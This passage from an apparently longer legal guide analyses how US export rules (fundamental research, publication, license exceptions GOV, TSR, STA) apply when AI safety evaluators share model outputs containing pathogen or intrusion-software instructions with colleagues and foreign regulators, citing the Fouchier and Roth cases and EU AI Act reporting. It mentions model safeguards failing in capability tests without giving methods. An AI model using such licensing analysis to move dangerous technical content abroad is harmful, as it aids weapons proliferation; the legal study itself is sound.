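If the newspaper prints the article without the laboratory steps, only the printed text becomes public. The earlier submission still qualifies under § 734.7(a)(5) if the nonprofit wanted the steps printed and the editor cut them. Once the two agree on the cut, the nonprofit no longer intends to publish the steps, so sending the editor a corrected version of them would not qualify.

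### The Dutch license for Ron Fouchier's manuscript

European Union law had no comparable rule for submissions in 2012, when the virologist Ron Fouchier tried to publish research on bird flu. His team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and had written a step-by-step account for *Science*, a US journal. The Dutch government treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export of listed technology under EU Regulation 428/2009.

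*Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) reports the first case of a European government requiring an export license for a manuscript going to an international journal. Exporting the manuscript without a license carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a €78,000 fine.

Fouchier at first planned to publish without an export license (CIDRAP, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He applied for one under protest on April 24, 2012, and the Dutch government granted it three days later. In a 2012 letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker, the state secretary responsible, cited favorable advice from the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity and the US government's decision to follow it.

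*Science* published the paper on June 22. A similar paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, based partly in Wisconsin, had appeared in *Nature* on May 2. In a letter on this kind of research, the European Society for Virology blamed the license requirement for the difference in timing (ESV 2015).

The medical center challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the work qualified for two exemptions in the EU regulation because the methods were already in the public domain and the work was basic scientific research into how flu viruses spread. The District Court of North Holland in Haarlem rejected both arguments on September 20, 2013. Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* summarizes the court's reasoning. The court held that exemptions from a regulation meant to stop the spread of weapons should be narrow. It found that Fouchier's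 team had used known methods but had made choices that led to new results. It also considered making the virus transmissible between mammals a practical goal, so it did not count the research as basic. The court accepted that licensing could delay science but gave preventing proliferation a higher priority.

The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015 without deciding whether either exemption applied. The district court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had received an unconditional license and winning could not have improved his position.

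The annulment did not establish a right to publish without a license. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity at the Dutch academy of sciences, said in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that the common view was that researchers still had to ask for a license, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying. In the 2015–2016 parliamentary session, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that researchers must check before publishing whether they need a license.

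The outcome depended heavily on the wording of the exemptions. The EU regulation defined public-domain information as technology or software that "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Section 734.7 opens with nearly the same condition but also covers submissions to editors, which the EU definition did not. A manuscript being sent to a journal was therefore not yet in the public domain under the EU regulation.

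The EU also defined basic scientific research by its purpose, excluding work "primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The US exclusion for fundamental research depends instead on whether researchers ordinarily publish such results and are free to do so. Charatsis concludes that the H5N1 manuscripts would have qualified under the US definition. Even without that exclusion, an American author could have sent such a paper to a foreign journal for publication without a license under the pre-2016 EAR.

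It was also unclear how far the Dutch requirement extended. Regulation 428/2009 controlled exports from the EU, and ESV wrote that nobody knew whether Fouchier could have published in a European journal without permission. Van der Bruggen thought that publishing in such a journal should formally need no license, but noted that an online article reaches the rest of the world within minutes. Charatsis reports the virologists' society's estimate that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 manuscripts a year with information on listed pathogens.

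The EU has since replaced the 2009 regulation with Regulation 2021/821, and the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) advises research organizations on complying with it. Complying with the EAR does not excuse anyone from foreign export law. If the nonprofit wrote a paper containing part C with a co-author in Rotterdam, it could share the draft under § 734.7(a)(5). But if the co-author submitted the paper from Rotterdam to a US journal, the Dutch authorities might require a license.

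## When AI safety research counts as fundamental research

The fundamental-research exclusion in § 734.8 has no list of permitted recipients, unlike the submission rule, which lets researchers show unpublished work to editors and a few others. Under the exclusion, researchers can discuss results with a foreign colleague, take on a foreign student to help produce them, or email a draft abroad without a license, long before they submit anything. The exclusion applies only if they intend to publish the results and are free to do so.

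### The definition and the intention to publish

The current text of § 734.8, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly in their field. The researchers must also not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology or software that comes out of such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it.

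Under the section, researchers intend to publish a result "to the extent" that they are free to publish it without restriction, so wanting to publish is not enough if someone else can forbid it. A project can therefore be partly covered. If a team may publish its scores but not its transcripts, the exclusion covers only the scores.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat research intended for publication as fundamental, whether or not a journal ever accepts it. They distinguish fundamental research from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production.

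The words "ordinarily published" could cause trouble for part C, the nonprofit's appendix of model outputs. If evaluators generally publish scores but withhold working protocols, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could argue that the field does not ordinarily publish results like part C, even if this nonprofit wants to publish it. However, BIS wrote in its pre-2016 questions and answers that the "actual and intended openness" of results primarily determines whether research counts as fundamental. That answer favors a team that is about to publish everything, but it is old guidance and did not concern a team more open than the rest of its field.

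The exclusion does not cover physical items. Two commenters on the 2016 rule asked to include commodities, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) refused because the policy behind the exclusion applies only to technology and software. The nonprofit could not, for example, rely on the exclusion to mail a bacterial culture to Brazil.

### Reviews before publication

Research can still count as fundamental under section 734.8 if a paper is reviewed before publication only to check whether publishing it would endanger patent rights, provided that the delay is temporary. A sponsor may also check whether the paper accidentally reveals proprietary information that the sponsor gave the researchers. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centers can use any appropriate release system that their institution has set up.

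The purpose of a sponsor's review matters more than its name. According to an old answer from the Bureau of Industry and Security, research stops being fundamental if the sponsor will use the review to consider keeping the new results as trade secrets, even if the sponsor would need the researcher's cooperation to do so.

An AI company may well review papers for more than § 734.8 allows, such as whether a paper would help a competitor or spread a dangerous technique. Reviewing for danger may be wise, but § 734.8 does not list it as a permitted purpose, so researchers are not free to publish if the company can block a paper on that ground. The nonprofit could still ask an outside biosecurity expert to read a draft without losing the exclusion, as long as it remained free to ignore the expert's advice.

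Work that researchers voluntarily submit to the US government for review still qualifies if they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. If researchers have accepted restrictions, the results qualify once those restrictions expire or the other party lifts them.

### Controlled inputs and withheld results

Two notes to paragraph (a) limit what the exclusion covers. Under Note 1, it does not apply to controlled technology released to researchers so they can do the research. Suppose a developer lends a university team a confidential protocol for growing a listed pathogen, to use in grading a model's answers. The team's findings may be fundamental research, but the protocol is an input, and showing it to a Brazilian student on the team could require a license.

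The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first proposed a longer note that named information, equipment and software as inputs. Six commenters objected that it narrowed fundamental research arbitrarily, and BIS adopted the shorter note instead. The intention to publish matters for inputs too. In an old answer, BIS considered a company that wanted to share proprietary information with a university group that included a Chinese researcher. The company needed no license if it had no right to keep that information out of publications, but it needed a license or a license exception if the two sides had agreed not to publish it.

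Model outputs can arise during research or be inputs to it. When evaluators prompt a model themselves, its answers arise during their research. If the developer instead gives them a file of answers that its own staff had already collected, the file looks like an input. The same protocol could therefore have a different status depending on who ran the model.

Under Note 2, technology in research results becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary. Evaluators who responsibly leave dangerous steps out of a paper therefore bring those steps back under the EAR. They might argue that withholding a protocol for public safety does not affect the exclusion, because the definition of fundamental research mentions only proprietary and national security reasons. But Note 2 has no such limit, and people who withhold a protocol do not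 intend to publish it.

The word "once" suggests the change is not retroactive. Suppose the nonprofit plans to print part C in full and emails a draft to a research partner in Brazil on Monday. On Wednesday, its board decides to withhold the laboratory steps. The Monday email was outside the EAR, but sending the same steps again on Thursday would require a license or an exception.

### From the 1985 directive to a single test

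The definition of fundamental research goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in 1985. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2016 that many regulations and compliance programs had adopted the directive's wording.

Before that year's revision, § 734.8 had separate tests for different institutions. Research at an accredited US university normally counted as fundamental. Company research counted only "at such time and to the extent that" the researchers were free to publish without restriction or delay based on proprietary concerns or specific national security controls. The company test also applied to anyone who worked elsewhere, so it would have covered the nonprofit.

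The 2016 rule replaced these tests with a single test. BIS had suggested defining fundamental research as "non-proprietary", but twenty commenters objected, most because the word was vague, and BIS adopted the current language about whether researchers have accepted restrictions. It also added mathematics to the definition. Thirty-two commenters asked BIS to cover software or source code as well as technology, pointing out that researchers may write their findings in code. BIS agreed, which helps evaluators who want to share test code.

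BIS still presumes that university research is fundamental, although it removed that statement from the regulation. The presumption does not apply if the work fails to meet the definition of fundamental research. Merging the separate university and corporate provisions changed little in practice for company researchers, because they usually still need their employer's permission to publish.

### Pressure through funding in 2025 and 2026

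Neither the directive nor the exclusion appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The text of § 734.8 in the official print (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) matches the current online version, and both cite only the 2016 rule as its source. The Bureau's summary of the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips does not mention fundamental research. In November 2025, COGR (2025), an association of research universities, still treated NSDD-189 as the basis for the exclusion and cautioned universities about research that moves from open inquiry into proprietary development.

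The law firm Mayer Brown nevertheless warned in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (March 2026) that recent government actions suggested a "potential narrowing" for projects or collaborators with elevated national security risks.

Since then the government has acted mainly through research funding. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that the foundation moved in July from case-by-case approval to a full ban on work with restricted entities and their employees. In August, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) called for barring fundamental-research funding to high-risk entities, including companies on a federal list of Chinese military companies. Its chapter on protecting research promises updated export controls but does not propose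 narrowing the exclusion. Peck (2026) reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that by October the Pentagon had ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding.

A university can lose a grant under such policies without any change to the export status of its results. However, Section 734.8 treats a government limit on which "categories of persons" may take part in funded research as a national security control. A grant condition that bars employees of listed institutions might arguably count as such a control, and the fundamental-research exclusion would then depend on obeying that condition.

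### Five research settings

The table assumes that the researchers themselves want to publish everything and that the work is otherwise fundamental research.

| Setting | When the results qualify | When they do not |
|---|---|---|
| University group with no limits on publication | From the start | After the group accepts a sponsor's restrictions or decides to withhold results |
| Company team cleared to publish | From the clearance | Before it, or if the company reverses the decision before publication |
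| Company employee bound by confidentiality, employer undecided | Only if the employer later permits publication | Until then |
| Outside evaluator whose contract lets the developer veto publication | After the developer waives the veto or it expires | From the signing of the contract |
| Government-funded test with access limits | After the team has met every control and is free to publish | While any control remains unmet |

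The university group can claim the exclusion most easily, but a single clause in a sponsorship agreement can disqualify its research. If a company pays for a study of model deception and reserves the right to suppress unfavorable results, it has restricted publication, even if it never uses that right.

For the company team, the scope of the clearance is as important as its date. In its old answer about the Vietnamese colleague, the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that the company had cleared everything the researcher intended to share. An AI company that clears a ten-page paper has not cleared the transcripts behind it, and press office approval to discuss the main finding would not clear them either.

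Outside evaluators often work under contracts of this kind. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a growing field of organizations, such as Apollo Research and METR, that test companies' models before or after release. This testing requires access to some of the industry's most sensitive intellectual property. The report proposes technical, procedural and contractual safeguards for that access, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

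The evaluators can accept such safeguards and still qualify for the exclusion. The developer can ask to see a draft to remove confidential details it supplied, such as a description of the model's architecture. But the research would not qualify if the developer could veto the evaluators' own findings. A contract could instead give the developer thirty days to comment and then leave the evaluators free to publish whatever they like, because a delay alone does not disqualify the research.

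Section 734.8 permits only a sponsor to review a paper for proprietary information, and it is unclear whether a developer that provides access but no money is a "sponsor". Providing a model that is highly valuable to the study looks like sponsorship in kind, and the reason for allowing the review applies equally. But evaluators who fund their own work would be safer with a contract that never lets the developer block publication. To keep the developer's confidential details out of the paper, the evaluators could agree to protect those inputs, which Note 1 leaves subject to the EAR anyway.

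A separate note covers government-funded research. If the Defense Department pays for a test of whether a model can find flaws in industrial control software, it might take ninety days to review each paper and require its approval for every foreign team member. Both conditions are specific national security controls. A general reminder in the contract that export laws apply, or that the government may classify the results, is not a specific control.

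The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once answered, on almost the same facts, that exports consistent with the controls still qualified. A foreign team member whom the department had approved could therefore see results during the ninety days. The current note is worded more strictly. It requires the researchers both to have satisfied all the controls and to be free to publish without restriction. Read literally, it delays the exclusion until the review is over. BIS did not discuss this difference when it adopted the note, so a team should not count on the older answer. Even under that answer, breaking the controls could bring EAR penalties, including criminal ones, on top of penalties for breach of contract.

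The Bureau of Industry and Security said, in response to a comment on the 2016 rule, that it could control unclassified technology. It rejected as incorrect the commenter's view that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it funded.

### Why an insider can rarely use the exclusion

The employee in the table has accepted a confidentiality agreement, and under paragraph (b) results qualify only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them. The employer's silence does not give the employee that freedom. The wording of Note 2 might suggest that the employee is in a stronger position, because the note applies once someone decides to restrict results and this employer has not decided anything.

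An insider typically wants to disclose something because the employer is keeping it secret, and that secrecy defeats the exclusion. Resigning doesn't help if the confidentiality agreement continues after the job ends. The insider's own determination to make the results public doesn't help either, because section 734.8 depends on permission to publish. Under the rule for submissions to editors, by contrast, the sender's intention may well be enough, which is why a leak to a newspaper was at least arguable.

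Whistleblower laws may fill part of the gap, but probably not this part. A law that stops an employer from punishing an employee for reporting to a particular agency does not free the employee to publish the results without restriction.

An insider could rely on § 734.8 in some cases, for example if the company cleared a paper but neglected to post it, or if a confidentiality period ran out. The insider would need to check that the permission covered the technical details and that the company had not since decided to withhold them.

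Most insiders will not need the exclusion, because an account of how managers ignored a failed safety test is not technology. Export controls become a problem when the evidence for the report is a transcript that would help someone make a listed pathogen or build intrusion software.

### Sharing interim results with a foreign colleague

Researchers can share unpublished results with a foreign colleague if the results come from fundamental research and the researchers are free to publish them and intend to do so. In its old answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this to a professor who wanted to discuss new work on ceramics and composite materials with a visiting Chinese scientist. The professor probably needed no license, even if they met in China. BIS gave the same answer about writing to an Iranian expert, even though the technology required a license for every destination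 except Canada. Treasury Department sanctions on Iran are a separate matter.

BIS warned the professor to assume that the visitor would later be debriefed about anything of military value in such a conversation. It offered to arrange advice from government scientists but left the choice to the professor.

Researchers who work together may share more than results. When the professor asked about joining the colleague in a laboratory in China, BIS answered that applying personal knowledge or technical experience abroad was an export and might need a license. Under the present rules, explaining unpublished know-how in a laboratory can still be a release. For example, an evaluator on a video call with a colleague in São Paulo can describe what a study found. If they start discussing how to fix the colleague's own experiment, the evaluator may begin to draw on controlled knowledge from outside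 the study.

The researchers may ask the colleague not to circulate a draft before publication. The draft would then fail the general test in § 734.7. But the test in § 734.8 is whether the researchers are free to publish, and a temporary request to a reader does not limit that freedom.

The nonprofit could therefore send a colleague in Brazil a draft of part B, its methods and scores, while still correcting the figures. It could also send part C if it were free to publish the appendix and intended to print it in full. Note 2 has no exception for copies already abroad if the nonprofit later decides to withhold the laboratory steps. In that case, it should tell the colleague, because forwarding the steps to someone in a third country might need a US license.

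### The conviction of John Roth

John Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, went to prison for sharing restricted project data with foreign students. The facts come from the federal appeals court decision in his case, the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011). Roth, whom the courts called a published author on plasmas, consulted for Atmospheric Glow Technologies and held a minority stake in it. The company, which was developing plasma devices to control the flight of small military drones, won an Air Force contract in 2004.

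Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls, and the contract terms barred foreign nationals from the project. He still brought in a Chinese graduate student, Xin Dai, who eventually gained access to the weekly reports. When Roth proposed to replace Dai with an Iranian student, the university's export control officer became involved. Roth told her that the subject of the research was in the public domain. She concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase abroad.

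In May 2006 Roth flew to China to lecture, carrying a printed weekly report, a flash drive with project reports and a laptop that held a related proposal to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Nobody opened the electronic files there, but Roth had Dai send a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address. A jury convicted him in 2008 of conspiracy, fifteen illegal exports and wire fraud. He received 48 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

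The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in January 2011. Roth had argued that the data were not defense articles because the devices would first be tested on a commercially available aircraft. The court held that the controls apply to every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. It also held that to violate the controls willfully, a defendant must know that the conduct is unlawful but need not know that the item is on the Munitions List. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, as reported in Export Law Blog's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal* (2011).

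The case arose under the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR, and the court did not interpret § 734.8. Roth's appeal also did not depend on the public-domain claim he had made to the university. Even so, an AI evaluator on a restricted government contract could easily make the same mistake. A large published literature on how models find software flaws does not free the evaluator to share the project's unpublished results.

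## Confidential reports to foreign regulators and testing bodies

The nonprofit may decide that nobody should publish part C, its appendix of pathogen instructions, but that some foreign officials need to see it. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU. Either body might want the appendix, and the nonprofit would ask both to keep it secret.

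A request for confidentiality normally rules out both exclusions. The report may still be lawful, because many disclosures to allied governments need no license.

### Why confidentiality defeats both exclusions

A confidential filing does not count as published, because it reaches only officials and they have to keep it secret.

The rule for submissions to editors also does not cover reports to regulators, who are not among its permitted recipients. It does allow submissions to researchers conducting fundamental research, and the UK institute employs scientists who publish. But the sender must also intend the material to become public, so an appendix that a nonprofit marks "for officials only" does not qualify.

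The fundamental-research exclusion does not apply either, because the nonprofit has decided to withhold the laboratory steps. The possibility that the AI Office will publish a summary one day makes no difference.

That exclusion can still cover a private report that is only an early copy of a public one, just as it covers a draft sent to a colleague. It would not cover an annex that the nonprofit plans to leave out of the public version.

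The purpose of the report does not change its export status. According to BIS, a sender's obligations depend on five types of facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do. The sender's motive is not among them. A protocol for growing a pathogen has the same classification whether the nonprofit sends it to warn a health ministry or sells it to a fertilizer company. A public-health purpose or a foreign law requiring the report can support a license application, but neither replaces the license. The EAR has no general exception for information that a foreign regulator demands.

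### License answers for London and Brussels

If the content needs no license for the recipient's country, the nonprofit can send it privately under the EAR, subject to the usual checks on restricted parties and weapons-related uses.

The recipient here is the agency, regardless of its staff's citizenship. BIS defines "foreign person" to include foreign governments, their agencies and diplomatic missions, and international organizations. An American who collects the appendix for a foreign embassy in Washington is therefore collecting it for a foreign person.

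The nonprofit can send the UK institute its main finding (part A) and its methods and scores (part B) without a license. Part C doesn't need a license either, because the United Kingdom is in the Australia Group.

The Country Chart has no row for the European Union, so for the AI Office the nonprofit checks Belgium, where the file is going. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which sorts countries into groups for licensing, puts Belgium in the Australia Group too. All three parts can go to Brussels without a license. The same would be true if officials opened the file in Luxembourg or Paris, because every EU member state belongs to the Australia Group.

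Different subject matter in part C would change some of these answers. In the table, GOV and STA are license exceptions.

| Content | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | Health ministry in Brasília |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | No license | No license | No license |
| Part B | No license | No license | No license |
| Part C as written, on a listed pathogen | No license | No license | License |
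| Part C if it concerned producing ricin or saxitoxin | License, or possibly GOV | License | License |
| Part C if it concerned developing intrusion software | No license | License, or STA | License, unless an exception applies |

Where part C needs a license, the nonprofit can replace the laboratory steps with a description of them. It could report which stage of the work the model helped with, how many steps the experts judged correct, and how the safeguards failed. Officials could use that version to warn laboratories or press the developer for better safeguards, but they could not check the experts' judgment that the instructions work. A testing body with its own access to the model could run similar tests and examine the answers.

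Although the nonprofit can email part C to the UK institute without a license, forwarding it to a contractor in Brazil would be a reexport under US rules and would require one. The nonprofit cannot protect itself by not asking whether the institute plans to forward it. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and it infers that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. A cover note that gives the classification and explains the limits on forwarding would be a sensible precaution.

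### License Exceptions GOV, TSR and STA

None of the three license exceptions that look relevant to a private report helps with part C as written, because reports to London and Brussels don't need an exception and a report to Brasília doesn't qualify for any of the three. The exceptions matter for other recipients and subjects.

Paragraph (c) of GOV, set out in the eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, lets a sender export most items to an agency of a "cooperating government" for official use within the territory of any such government. The cooperating governments are the national governments of Singapore, Taiwan and the countries in Group A:1. Group A:1 is made up of the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, except Malta, Russia and Ukraine.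 Brazil is not a member of the Arrangement. Paragraph (c) does not require a signed statement from the recipient or advance notice to BIS.

A sender cannot use it for listed encryption technology, items controlled for nuclear nonproliferation reasons, or cybersecurity items, which include technology for intrusion software. It also excludes everything on the Very Sensitive List, which is a supplement to the Commerce Control List, and it allows items on the Sensitive List only for close allies and NATO.

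Paragraph (c) does not exclude technology for pathogens or toxins. A different paragraph of § 740.11, on cooperative programs run by the US government, expressly excludes items controlled for chemical and biological weapons reasons, which suggests that BIS did not mean to exclude them from paragraph (c). Read literally, GOV would let the nonprofit send ricin instructions to the UK institute and part C to the health ministry of Singapore, which is outside the Australia Group. These results are surprising enough that a careful sender would ask BIS first.

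The AI Office probably does not qualify for GOV, because the Commission is not a national government. A national authority in Berlin or Paris would not have this problem. BIS's *Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations for the Use of License Exceptions* (2017) extended the term to civil intergovernmental organizations whose members are all cooperating governments. The European Space Agency qualifies, but the European Aviation Safety Agency, the United Nations and the World Bank do not. The EU would not meet this condition either, because Group A:1 leaves out Malta, and Cyprus is not on the list of Wassenaar members in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743*. BIS did not discuss the Commission there, so this is an inference.

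According to BIS's *§ 740.6 Technology and software under restriction (TSR)*, a sender can use TSR only if national security is the sole reason for the license requirement, the list entry is marked "TSR—Yes", and the destination is in Country Group B, a long list that includes Brazil. Part C doesn't qualify because it is controlled for chemical and biological weapons reasons. TSR might cover, for example, a model's design for a listed laser if the entry has the mark.

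Before sending anything under TSR, the sender needs a written assurance from the recipient. The recipient must promise not to release the technology, without US permission, to nationals of countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, and not to export certain products made with it to those countries. A letter is enough, but if the assurance is part of a licensing agreement, it must continue after the agreement expires. If a ministry will not sign, the sender needs a license and must explain in the application why it could not get the assurance.

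Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is the most useful of the three for a report on hacking tools. The eCFR's *§ 740.20 License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* covers items controlled for several reasons, including national security, when they are sent to destinations in Group A:5. Belgium is in that group, so a sender could use STA to give the AI Office instructions for developing intrusion software. Some software reports may not need STA, because the EAR separately exempts vulnerability disclosure.

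STA is much less useful for biology. The STA section excludes technology for producing listed pathogens and everything in ECCN 1E351, the entry on disposal. It also excludes two toxins, which it identifies as items 14 and 15 of the toxin list in ECCN 1C351. The section on chemical and biological controls, as published by BIS, lists the toxins that need a license everywhere as items 15 and 16. One of the two texts may be out of date, so the mismatch is not a safe basis for sending saxitoxin instructions under STA. Encryption items and items controlled for chemical weapons reasons are also ineligible, as is anything that needs a license because of the end user or end use.

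The sender must give the recipient the ECCN and, before sending, obtain a signed statement in which the recipient agrees to follow the EAR and to give the US government its records on the items if asked. Government recipients in Group A:5 do not have to sign. Whether that exemption covers the Commission is unclear, for the same reason as under GOV. A foreign regulator could well refuse to promise the US government access to its records.

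STA has simpler paperwork for a meeting in the United States. If a Belgian official visits San Francisco and reads the document there, the nonprofit only has to notify the official in writing that the EAR limits further disclosure. Both must keep a copy of the notice.

Under the eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any license exception, including these three, to protect national security or foreign policy interests, and it need not give notice. No license exception can be used if a party to the transaction is on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.

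### An individual license or a US agency

The nonprofit has to apply to BIS for an individual license to send the full part C to Brasília. The application identifies the technology, the ministry and the intended use. BIS exempts foreign government agencies from some supporting documents and gives a ministry of health as an example. The exemption does not cover city or state health departments.

BIS and other federal departments would consider whether the export could contribute to biological weapons. The regulations allow at most 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, although the government can pause this period in some circumstances. If BIS plans to refuse a license, it sends the applicant a letter explaining why, and the refusal takes effect 45 days later unless the applicant gives a reason that BIS accepts. A license may carry conditions, such as a ban on sharing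 the appendix outside the ministry.

The nonprofit could instead give part C to a US agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models. Giving the appendix to CAISI within the United States is not an export, because the US government is not a foreign person. Under paragraph (b) of GOV, an agency can itself export items for its own official use or to carry out certain government programs with foreign governments.

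However, the agency cannot just forward the nonprofit's warning, because under the eCFR text, paragraph (b) is unavailable when an agency acts as a "transmittal agent" for someone outside the US government. The agency would need its own official reason for telling the Brazilian government, and the nonprofit would lose control over whether and when the warning arrived.

### Who the exporter is when an employee sends the report

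An AI company's employee who wants to warn a foreign regulator also needs to know who counts as the exporter. BIS defines the exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". BIS, then called BXA, wrote that it had clarified the definition so that every transaction would clearly have a responsible party. It was thinking mainly of sellers, buyers and their freight agents.

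If the company's compliance officer emails a report to the AI Office as part of the job, the company is the exporter. The officer acts with the company's authority, and the company has to determine whether it needs a license.

The definition of exporter fits a dissenting employee badly, because the employee controls the email in practice but has no authority from the company to send it. Just Security gives the example of an engineer who emails technical drawings abroad, and treats either the engineer or the employer as the exporter. The article is not about whistleblowers, and the definition does not settle which of the two would be the exporter if the employer had forbidden the email.

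The employee could be liable either way. BIS's *§ 758.3 Responsibilities of parties to the transaction* requires everyone who participates in a transaction subject to the EAR to comply with those regulations, even if they act through an agent. The employee could lawfully show part C to a lawyer who is a US citizen, but asking the lawyer to forward it to Brasília would not avoid the license requirement.

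Just Security notes that civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be penalized even if it made an honest mistake about the classification. The company might escape liability for an employee's email that it had forbidden and could not have prevented. BIS takes a similar view when a hacker steals a company's files without the company's help, but it has not extended that view to employees' actions.

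An employee acting alone has fewer realistic options than a company:

| Permission | Could a lone employee use it? |
|---|---|
| No license required | Yes. It depends on the content and the country, so the employee needs nobody's signature |
| GOV | Yes, for a national agency, if the content is eligible |
| STA | With difficulty. The recipient's statement names the exporter, although a national agency in Group A:5 does not have to provide one |
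| TSR | Rarely. A foreign ministry would have to send a written assurance first |
| Individual license | Hardly ever |

The individual license is the worst fit for an employee. The exporter obtains the license, so the employee would have to claim authority over the company's information that the company has not given. The employee would also have to tell the US government about the planned disclosure and perhaps wait months for an answer.

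The most practical course is to leave the technology out of the report. An account of what the model did and which managers ignored it needs no export license, though a confidentiality agreement may still forbid sharing it. If the regulator has legal powers over the company, it can then demand the transcripts, and the company would have to handle the licensing.

### Reports under the EU AI Act

Large developers face these questions routinely under the EU AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate their models and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act also requires officials to protect confidential information, which encourages frank reporting but confirms that a filing is not published.

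In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how a company can comply. A company that follows its safety and security chapter gives the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report describes the risks, tests and safeguards, and includes random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations. Samples from a test of biological capabilities could look much like part C.

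The code asks for the report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to the company. The exception is not limited to European law, so a US company could rely on US law.

It is less clear that every EAR control counts as a national security law. BIS classes controls imposed for chemical and biological weapons reasons as foreign policy controls, which its definitions separate from national security controls. The AI Office could cite that classification if a company redacted instructions for making ricin. The company would answer that the 2018 Act behind the EAR, as a whole, serves national security. The company would probably have the stronger argument, because the ricin control is meant to keep weapons from spreading.

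The word "require" limits the exception more. Belgium can receive part C without a license, so the EAR does not require a company to hide it from officials in Brussels, and a company that removed it would be doing so by choice. Instructions for developing intrusion software are a closer case, because the company could send them under STA if it completed the paperwork. Ricin instructions need a license for Belgium, so the company would have to redact them at least until BIS granted one.

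Under the code, the first incident report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A company could not count on getting an export license in that time. But the first report mainly has to cover what happened, when, which model was involved and who was harmed, and a company can provide that without disclosing technology. If later reports need technical detail, it can apply for a license.

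The AI Office also opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches of the Act, anonymously if they wish, in any official EU language. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation, but it does not affect US export rules. An employee in San Francisco who uploads a file to the channel is exporting it to the EU, and the channel's encryption and anonymity do not change whether the export needs a license. Most pathogen transcripts can still go through the channel without one.

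### Voluntary testing in the UK and Mythos 5.1

The UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to hand over models or reports, so it relies on cooperation. Developers often let it test models before release, and according to Hurel and colleagues, it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Companies and nonprofits can also send it findings voluntarily. Export law is seldom an obstacle, since the EAR gives the UK some of its most favorable treatment.

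On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the first Mythos model. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had not given the model to the UK institute before launch, although comparable US organizations had received it. The newspaper described this as the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before release.

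Anthropic gave no public reason. ITPro asked the company for one and had received no reply when it published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. UK officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among US companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, called the report "just the start of what is to come" and argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

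Neither outlet attributes the decision to export law. Both mention the temporary restrictions that the US government placed on two earlier Anthropic models in June, but only as background. There is also some evidence against a general legal barrier. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 at about the same time, after months of talks, though it did not have Mythos 5.1 either. Those facts are consistent with a restriction specific to Anthropic or to this model, but also with an ordinary business decision.

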